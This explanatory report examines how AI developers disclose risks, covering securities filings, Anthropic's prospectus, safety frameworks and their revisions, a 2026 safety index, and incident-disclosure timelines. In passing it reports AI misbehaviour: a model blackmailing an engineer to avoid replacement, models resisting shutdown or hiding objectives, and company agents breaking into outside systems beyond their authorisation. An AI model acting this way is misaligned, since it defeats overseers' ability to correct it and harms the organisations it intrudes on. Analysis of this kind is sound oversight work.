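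All these disclosures are unusual. Wan and colleagues found in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index that developers were especially secretive about how their models were used after release and what effects they had. The 2024 edition had also found that the whole industry disclosed little about effects after release. According to Stanford's announcement of the 2025 results, ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, such as energy use, carbon emissions or water use. Google was one of the ten, despite its figure for a single prompt. Developers also generally choose which effects to measure, which limits what they can disclose.

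### What companies have to tell investors

Companies have less freedom to withhold material information, which is information a reasonable investor would consider important. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that whether a possible future event is material depends on how likely it is and how large its effect would be, so even an unlikely event can be material if it would ruin the company.

A company with publicly traded shares in the United States has to file a 10-K every year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This public report covers the company's business and finances, and its "Risk Factors" section describes the most significant risks to the company or its shares. Executives can face lawsuits or criminal charges over false or incomplete filings.

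In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The filings came from more than 7,000 companies and covered 2020 to 2024. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that were not about AI. They could not tell how many relevant passages used other words, so their totals are probably slightly low.

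The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk section rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, mostly after 2022. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Evidently many firms, or their lawyers, worry about AI even when they don't consider it central to the business.

The researchers read 444 sentences from 50 filings to find out what the companies were worried about. The filings came from the ten largest technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had mentioned AI for the first time in 2024 and only as a risk. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. Companies also wrote about cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI, but many passages were generic or didn't explain what the company was doing to reduce the risk. A bank that warns of AI-assisted fraud is usually describing a danger to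 itself, so a rise in such warnings is weak evidence of how much harm companies' own systems do to others.

The SEC does enforce its rules. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite 583 enforcement actions and $8.2 billion in financial remedies in fiscal year 2024, although a single judgment against the cryptocurrency company Terraform Labs accounts for more than half of the money. The FDA, by comparison, has issued only a handful of formal notices about missing trial results. But enforcement doesn't guarantee useful reports. When the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity, companies wrote more about it, but researchers disagree about whether their disclosures improved.

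### What 50 companies reported

Besides securities filings, many companies publish sustainability reports that discuss AI, and some publish separate reports on AI. In November 2025 Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include several large developers, published a review of all three kinds of document. For this review, *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell read more than 200 reports and policies from 25 technology companies and 25 others, including banks, carmakers and retailers. They recorded whether each company covered a topic, and gave it the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases.

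| Topic | Any report | Financial reports | Sustainability reports | AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking laws on technology, or liability for it | 84% | 82% | 8% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, data loss and system failure | 80% | 78% | 10% | 10% |
| Bias and discrimination | 64% | 36% | 22% | 44% |
| Effects on the workforce | 32% | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| Harm to the environment | 30% | 12% | 24% | 8% |
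| What customers do with the company's AI | 30% | 26% | 8% | 10% |
| Global or national security | 6% | 4% | 2% | 2% |

Companies covered the dangers to themselves far more often than most of the dangers to others. The last row represents three of the 50 companies, all in technology. Some of the omissions are reasonable, since a supermarket that uses AI to order milk has little to report on national security. Allison-Hope and colleagues also found no quantitative measures in the reports and no formal disclosure of the risks of particular models. They withheld the companies' names, so readers can't check the entries or put pressure on the worst performers.

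Sustainability reporting uses two kinds of materiality. Information has financial materiality if it could influence investors or lenders, and impact materiality if it concerns the company's effects on people or the environment. Among the main international standards, those of the International Sustainability Standards Board cover financial materiality, those of the Global Reporting Initiative cover impact materiality, and the European Union's cover both.

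Draft recommendations on disclosure followed in July 2026. Under the review's plan, AI would fit into four headings that the international standards already share, so companies would not have to learn a new system. Under governance, a company explains who oversees AI. Under strategy, it explains how AI's risks and benefits affect its business model. Under the third heading, it describes how it identifies and manages its effects, risks and opportunities, and under the fourth, it gives measurements and targets. There, a developer could report, for instance, how many users it had referred to crisis services, using the same definition every year.

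This would make it easier to find the information and compare companies. But each company would still decide which topics were material to it, and would face no penalty for ignoring the recommendations. A developer could follow the format and still leave out its users' mental health because it judged the topic immaterial.

Ilan Strauss, Tim O'Reilly and their colleagues at the AI Disclosures Project propose using securities disclosure, which carries penalties. The proposal builds on O'Reilly's 2023 essay *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, which argued that companies already measure their AI systems in order to run them, and that regulators should require them to report those measurements regularly and in a standard form, as accounting rules do for money. Investors also employ analysts to read filings closely, which helps address the complaint that nobody reads disclosures.

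The approach has limits. It covers a private company only when that company sells securities to the public, and the SEC's staff know more about accounting than about neural networks. Most importantly, the law protects investors, so a company must report a measurement only if it matters to them.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company describes itself to investors in a prospectus before it first sells them shares. In the United States, the prospectus is part of a filing called an S-1. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC, and it made the filing public on 26 October. OpenAI had not published a prospectus by then. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It must now file an annual report called a 10-K.

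National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that, during the confidential stage, SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate its claims or say more about risks. The staff do not certify the result. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 94 pages, compared with 48 for Uber, 42 for Spotify and 38 for SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Xataka's *El folleto para salir a bolsa de Anthropic incluye 94 páginas*, the source of these counts, points out that companies have a reason to list every risk, because investors find it harder to sue over one that was disclosed. The length is therefore weak evidence of candour. It is more useful to compare what Anthropic told investors with what it had published before.

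On several subjects, the safety documents are more specific than the warnings to investors. Anthropic told investors that models could "resist shutdown" and engage in "blackmail" to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 had described an experiment in which the model, working at a fictional company, learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the emails implied that its replacement shared its values. Other safety researchers can use that description to design a test, which they could not do with the warning to investors alone.

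Neither Anthropic's disclosures to investors nor its own research establishes how its products affect mental health. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its risks include effects on mental health and children's safety, and that the mental health effects are "not yet fully understood". Anthropic reported in 2025 that people sought emotional support, advice or companionship in 2.9% of conversations on its app, but this figure measures demand rather than harm. The company's disclosures on jobs also leave the effects unmeasured. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes a passage that cites the Economic Index as one way the company studies economic disruption, though the Index counts tasks rather than lost jobs.

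The prospectus is more informative about the company as a whole, which a system card for one model has little reason to discuss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights a warning that Claude now does a growing share of the company's research, "including our safety research", so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic adds that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because they have become better at concealing their objectives. This should make readers more cautious about the R&D Automation Index and every later system card. Anthropic also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident.

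Readers disagreed about how frank these disclosures were. Nolan thought they were perhaps the "wildest set of risk disclosures" from any company preparing to go public. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The two are applying different standards. The warnings are extraordinary compared with Uber's, but "could pose" a risk to humanity is mild from a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

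The law may also lead companies to disclose less elsewhere. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) notes that Anthropic warns investors that its own public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". If a system card describes an alarming test and the share price later falls, shareholders may cite the card in court as proof that the company knew of the risk. The company's lawyers could respond by putting more in the prospectus or less in the card.

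### Harm that costs the company nothing

Anthropic covers many harms to society in its prospectus, but it describes them as risks to Anthropic. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that if models develop faster than safeguards, the result "could adversely affect our business". Anthropic presents even an incident caused by another developer as a threat to the industry's reputation. A prospectus is meant to inform investors, whose interests often overlap heavily with the public's because a catastrophe would also hurt the share price.

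The overlap between what matters to investors and what matters to the public shrinks when the company is unlikely to pay for the harm. Suppose attackers use a model to do $10 billion of damage to people who have never dealt with its developer, and there is a 5% chance that the victims can trace the attack to the model and win in court. The developer's expected cost is $500 million. If the company is worth $1 trillion, that is 0.05% of its value, and a reasonable investor might well ignore it even though the victims lost $10 billion. Investors who own shares in the whole market would bear some of that loss through other companies and may press for more disclosure, but a filing is about the value of the company that files it.

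Slow or scattered harms are the easiest to leave out, because nobody sues over them. Chakravorti found that Anthropic's risk section mentions overreliance on AI once and the loss of human skills not at all. He proposes that the company publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering harms to everyone else, who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. He and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that could serve as a starting point.

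Some of his examples show how hard such a statement would be to write. They include a Dutch fraud algorithm and Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for ChatGPT, and Anthropic was responsible for neither. A useful statement would need a rule for deciding which developer is responsible for which harms, particularly when a customer has built its own product on the model.

Anthropic already has a legal reason to report on its effects. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Delaware, where it is incorporated, requires a periodic statement on how it has served that purpose and those people. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort more than results. Delaware law also doesn't require the company to send the statement to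 anyone except its shareholders, and only they can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests.

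## Checking how a company says it manages systemic risk

Anthropic warned investors that AI could cause a catastrophe, but a developer's plan for preventing one is normally in its safety framework. These frameworks deal mostly with extreme dangers, such as biological weapons and models that escape human control. Anthropic's covers risks like "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" but leaves out slower harms to jobs or mental health, even if they are widespread.

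A framework consists mostly of promises to take certain actions if a model reaches certain capabilities. Nobody can check whether a company keeps such a promise until a model reaches the capability in question. Before then, outsiders can check whether the company has published a framework, whether its promises are specific enough for a breach to be identifiable, and whether the company has since rewritten it.

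### The parts of a framework, in order

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a useful example because it has every part a reader should look for, although Anthropic has since replaced that version.

A framework starts by naming the risks it covers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework covered two risks, which were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that can carry out AI research by itself. Anthropic also had hacking on a watch list, but set no threshold for it because the company had not decided what level of ability would call for stronger safeguards.

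Each named risk needs a threshold. A model reached Anthropic's lower weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. It reached the lower research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Honest experts could easily disagree about how much help is "significant". The research threshold is more definite, since Anthropic knows what it asks junior researchers to do.

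The company then has to commit to particular tests at particular times. Anthropic ran its full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. That meant either a gain equivalent to using four times as much computing power in training, or six months' worth of later improvements. Testers had to use copies without safety training, because someone who stole the model could remove that training. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to act as if the model had crossed that threshold. This rule put the burden of proof on the company, which matters because tests of whether a model could help someone build weapons are rarely conclusive.

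Once a model crossed the lower weapons threshold, its safeguards had to meet two standards, together called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The deployment standard required the model to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The security standard required Anthropic to protect the weights from criminal gangs and most other hackers, but not from a government that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic expected this protection to take roughly 5–10% of its employees, one of the few figures in the policy that an outsider could in principle check.

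Somebody also has to decide whether the tests and safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, made this decision. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, before going ahead, but they did not need the agreement of either.

The last part is what happens if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave equal protection. If it had none, it had to withdraw the model or delete the weights, depending on which standard it had failed to meet. It also promised not to train equally or more capable models until it met the security standard. Anthropic thought the strongest of these steps would rarely be necessary. The pause in training was narrower than its reputation suggests, because once the weights were secure, Anthropic could continue training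 even if its safeguards against misuse were unfinished.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish frameworks with most of these parts. According to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it had chosen them and describe its safeguards. Outsiders were meant to be able to check, since a note to the text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

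The frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Four companies joined the original 16 after Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that officials added names on 7 February, so some of the companies that joined late may have had little time to write theirs.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of companies that have published frontier AI safety policies. The table combines two copies of that list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, one from early 2025 and one from December 2025.

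| Outcome | Original 16 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published by the summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) | Magic |
| Published late | – | Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Still without a framework in December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

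Ten of the original 16 companies met the deadline, if xAI's draft counts. Nvidia was only slightly late, since METR's *Common Elements* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in March, including Nvidia's. IBM summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on a customer's own device.

A framework published on time could still lack much of what the company had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that ten of the 16 companies had not fully met the commitment, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. These grades depend on the group's own view of what makes a good framework, but it found vague thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

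Ten months later, a more detailed study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reached a similar conclusion. It scored 12 developers' frameworks and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored only 54%, but that is three times the median of about 18%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices their competitors already use.

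### Comparing two versions of Anthropic's policy

Companies often rewrite their frameworks, and when they announce a new version they naturally emphasise what they have added. A reader can get a fuller picture by comparing the old and new texts section by section, noting each new condition and each change of verb, such as "will" becoming "aim to". It is most useful to look for anything the company could now do that the earlier version forbade.

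Anthropic makes this comparison easy for most of its revisions by publishing a redline, a copy with the changes marked. It lists redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026. The table compares version 2.2 with version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Part | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
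| Named risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research, starting with AI |
| Threshold for AI research | Doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, then a higher threshold for dramatically faster progress | Being able to fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
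| Testing | Full assessment after a set gain in ability or six months of improvements | Evidence and reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safeguards | A fixed standard for the lower thresholds, with the higher ones unfinished | Existing protections kept or improved; separate plans for the company and recommendations for the industry |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the trust | The same two, but the board and the trust must approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks |
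| If safeguards are not ready | "We will pause training" until security is adequate | Delay only in certain situations, which depend on competitors |

Anthropic strengthened several parts of its policy. It added sabotage by AI systems to the risks the policy covers, such as a model secretly tampering with its successor's training. It also gave the board a vote in some cases. The new Risk Reports must cover internal models that pose significant extra risk, and Anthropic promised to acknowledge in these reports when a model is dangerous, even if competitors' models are no safer.

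The last row shows the main loss. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that a developer whose model could automate research make a strong case that stealing the weights would not make anyone, even a team backed by a leading government, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. But it says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations on its own.

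Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead, and that promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The other is when all its competitors at the frontier can make a strong case that their own models are safe, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. If Anthropic is level with two competitors and one of them is careless, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no lead and the careless competitor can't make a strong case for safety. The public would probably most want somebody to slow down in that situation.

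Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would have had to stop training more capable models if it could not secure their weights, even in a race with competitors. Under version 3.0, it could continue if its leaders judged the risk acceptable and explained why in a Risk Report. If the explanation relied heavily on competitors' behaviour, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve it.

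Anthropic's original commitment to pause was not quite as firm as it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready, which most people would take as a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitment was binding.

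Version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to build a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Read literally, the Seoul text gives Anthropic a fairly strong defence, because it describes all eight of its numbered commitments as approaches that "may evolve in the future", provided that companies publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. On that reading, however, any signatory can withdraw the strongest promise in the text by publishing its reasons.

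Anyone judging Anthropic's conduct also needs the version of its policy that was in force at the time. The company issued four more revisions by July, ending with version 3.4. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic states that it remains free to pause, which any company can do without a written policy.

### Competitors in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic did. Its first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and models at Critical also need them during development.

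The April version also says OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or release if a model approached a dangerous level before safeguards were ready. This was already weaker than Anthropic's pause provision, because Google could also respond with extra measures, such as more precise tests. In the February 2025 version, Google added that its adoption of the framework's measures "may depend" on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It presented some measures as recommendations for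 the industry, arguing that they do little good unless everyone uses them.

Google has since added coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts as progress. The index also criticises OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the tests. It criticises Google DeepMind because it is unclear which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

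OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all now make some safeguards conditional on what other companies do, but OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check. If OpenAI lowers its requirements because of a competitor, it has to announce the change, so an unannounced reduction would be a breach. Google set no comparable test for deciding when other companies have done enough. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of the situations described in its policy applies.

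### Would a pause by one company reduce the risk?

Anthropic justifies version 3.0 by arguing that the danger to society depends on every developer. It says that if one pauses while the rest continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

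Some invented numbers show what this argument requires. Suppose that in a given year a careful developer has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and two careless ones have a 3% chance each. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.995 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 6.4%.

If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to

1 − 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 5.9%.

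So a pause can reduce the risk even if everyone else continues. It does harm only if the careful developer's absence makes the others more dangerous, perhaps because they gain its customers or because nobody shows them better safeguards. A small effect would be enough to cancel the benefit. If the careless developers' chances rose from 3% to 3.25% each, the total would return to about 6.4%.

The argument is much weaker if the company that might pause is no safer than the rest. If three developers each pose a 3% risk and one pauses, the risk from each of the other two would have to rise to about 4.5% to cancel the benefit. Anthropic's case therefore depends on its being considerably more careful than its competitors. It may well be, but Anthropic is the main source of evidence for that.

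Critics reply that if each company promises to hold back only when the others do, the least careful one sets the standard for them all. The Future of Life Institute quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the Index's reviewers, accusing companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's text does not go that far, since it requires the company to argue that the benefits justify the risks. But he is right that Anthropic could make that argument about a model whose safeguards it thought fell short of its own recommendations.

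Conditional promises can also work well. Countries that distrust each other sign arms treaties in which each gives up weapons only if the others do. Those treaties specify what each side must do and usually provide for inspection. AI companies have not yet agreed to anything this specific. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three wanted other companies and countries to stop at the same time, but none had defined what would start or end a pause, or who would judge.

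Anthropic's admission that it will not keep an old promise has some value. Version 3.0 may describe more accurately how the company would behave in a close race, and in that sense be a gain in integrity. But competitors and governments had relied on the earlier text as an example of what a company could accept, and Anthropic has now shown them how a company can withdraw such a commitment.

### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

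The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June, and seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged each company's grades within each area, then averaged the results across areas.

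| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
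| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The most important finding about frameworks is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and thought the changes had undermined frameworks across the industry. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google frameworks broadly support this finding, though some of the three companies' original promises were firmer than others. The finding is more reliable than the grades because readers can check it against the documents.

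Small differences between grades mean little. The institute rounds scores down, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, while 2.3 would have been a C+, its grade in the previous edition. If four reviewers graded one area and one had given OpenAI a full letter more, its score in that area would have risen by 0.25 and its overall score by about 0.04, enough for a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published how often their two scorers agreed when scoring the White House commitments.

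The reviewers could also weight the indicators in each area however they liked. This let them focus on what they thought mattered most, but outsiders cannot work out why a company received its grade. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither had published one. The institute says these grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. That may be a fair way to judge a company's safety, but it makes the grade a poor guide to what the company itself has promised.

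The publisher is not neutral. The institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. This does not make their evidence wrong, and the institute publishes that evidence, but it does affect some indicators. Companies get credit on one of the ten information-sharing indicators for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe.

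The four companies that didn't answer the survey took the last four places. They may have had little to report, or they may have lost points because the institute had less evidence about them. xAI fell from fourth to seventh when it submitted nothing for the first time since the original edition, so some of its fall may not reflect any change in its safety work. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored much higher in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

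Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models, since the businesses that download them decide which controls to add. This objection is fair for some indicators. A developer cannot easily stop customers from removing safeguards from a model stored on their own computers, and Anthropic also conceded in version 2.2 that such a model might be unable to pass its tests. But a company can publish its thresholds and test results before it releases any weights, as Mistral promised at Seoul. AFP reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that the three Chinese developers in the Index also make open models and that all three scored higher than Mistral.

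### Did frameworks change what companies released?

A company that does what its framework requires might have done the same without one. The most revealing cases are those in which the framework required something the company had reason to avoid, or in which the company acted although the framework didn't require it to.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is fairly good evidence that a framework can matter. Anthropic had not established that the model passed the weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards, as its burden-of-proof rule required. A company without such a rule could easily have waited for clearer evidence. Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had made its security standard easier to meet by narrowing the range of insiders it had to protect against. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders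 working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 also excluded staff who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos to trusted partners because it was worried about the model's ability to find flaws in software. No threshold required this, since version 3.0 of its safety policy, published about six weeks earlier, had none for hacking. Anthropic presumably had other reasons to be careful, including the danger to its reputation and customers. Companies can therefore restrict a dangerous model without a written promise to do so, which makes it harder to tell whether a promise, when there is one, caused the restriction.

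OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking capability when it developed GPT-6 Astra. Its April 2025 framework required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

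On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

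The pause in internal work is the strongest evidence that the framework influenced OpenAI's decisions. Customers could not see that work, so a company worried only about a bad launch might have let it continue. OpenAI also described its decisions in the framework's terms, and the restrictions match the danger that the Critical level is meant to address.

But OpenAI had another strong reason to be careful, because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training and a hold on its largest planned training run, which OpenAI lifted on 28 August. Both steps came after the attack, and the company might have taken them without a framework. Axios also reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules because of the attack, so it was preparing to change its promises while applying them.

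The framework probably contributed less to OpenAI's decision to shelve its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped plans for a public release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The decision was probably expensive, as OpenAI gave up a flagship release while competitors were launching theirs.

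The April 2025 framework has no threshold for a model that exceeds its authority. It treats some related problems, such as a model undermining its own safeguards, as subjects for research. But it lists obedience as a possible safeguard for a model with dangerous abilities, so OpenAI could have concluded that GPT-6.1 Astra's safeguards were inadequate. The company could equally have acted because of the summer's incidents, or because a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product.

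To tell which it was, outsiders would need to know what level OpenAI assigned to GPT-6.1 Astra, which test the model failed and who made the decision. Anthropic has promised to explain such decisions in its Risk Reports. But those reports cover only public models and certain internal ones, so even under Anthropic's rules, a company could shelve a model without publishing its reasons.

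## Checking how promptly incidents are disclosed

A safety framework covers what a company will do before a model causes harm. After a model has caused harm or exceeded its authorisation, outsiders can check how long the company took to notice and then to tell anyone. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged such incidents, several of them break-ins at other organisations during tests. None of the main pledges made since 2023 sets a deadline for disclosing these incidents, so outsiders have to measure the delays themselves.

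### The five dates

A timeline of an incident needs five dates:

- the event, meaning the first day on which the model did the harm or exceeded its authority
- discovery, when the company knew that its own model was responsible
- notice to the people or organisations affected
- notice to a government
- publication, when anyone first described the incident in public

Recording who published first is also useful. If victims, researchers and reporters keep publishing before the company does, its promises of openness are not worth much, even if the delays look short.

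The date of discovery is the hardest to establish, because a company may receive a warning long before it understands what the warning means. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but the company did not connect it with the break-in until 20 July. The later date is fairer for measuring how quickly OpenAI disclosed what it knew. Earlier warnings belong in a separate note, because they show how well the company was monitoring for incidents.

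Time zones can also distort a count of the days between an incident and its disclosure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach of Australia's Medicare portal to 18 June and OpenAI's email to the government to 10 September, 84 days later. But the first date is in California time and the second is in Australian time. The breach happened on 19 June in Canberra, so the delay was 83 days when both dates use the same time zone.

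### The incidents of 2026

The table uses Australian dates for the Medicare case. It shows days from the start of each event, as a range where only the month is known. A dash marks a date missing from the table's published sources.

| Incident | Event | Company discovered it | Those affected told | Government told | First made public | Days from event to discovery | Days from event to publication |
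|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | – | 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI followed on 21 July | 9 | 5 (OpenAI: 10) |
| An OpenAI agent entered a Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | By 24 September, by Australia's prime minister | Up to 54 | Up to 97 |
| OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with messages | Spring | Weeks before publication | – | – | 4 September, by outside researchers and Reuters | – | – |
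| An OpenAI model uploaded a file so that it could cite it | October 2025 | 25 May | – | – | 16 September, by OpenAI | 206–236 | 320–350 |
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems | From April | – | – | – | 30 July, by Anthropic | – | 91–120 for the earliest |
| Google's incident | May | – | – | – | September, in a press report that Google confirmed | – | 93–152 |
| Meta's model entered an outside organisation's systems | – | – | – | – | August, by Meta | – | – |

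Only the first two rows are nearly complete, partly because others disclosed information about the incidents. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The Medicare dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that an Australian minister released on 23 November at a senator's request, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported.

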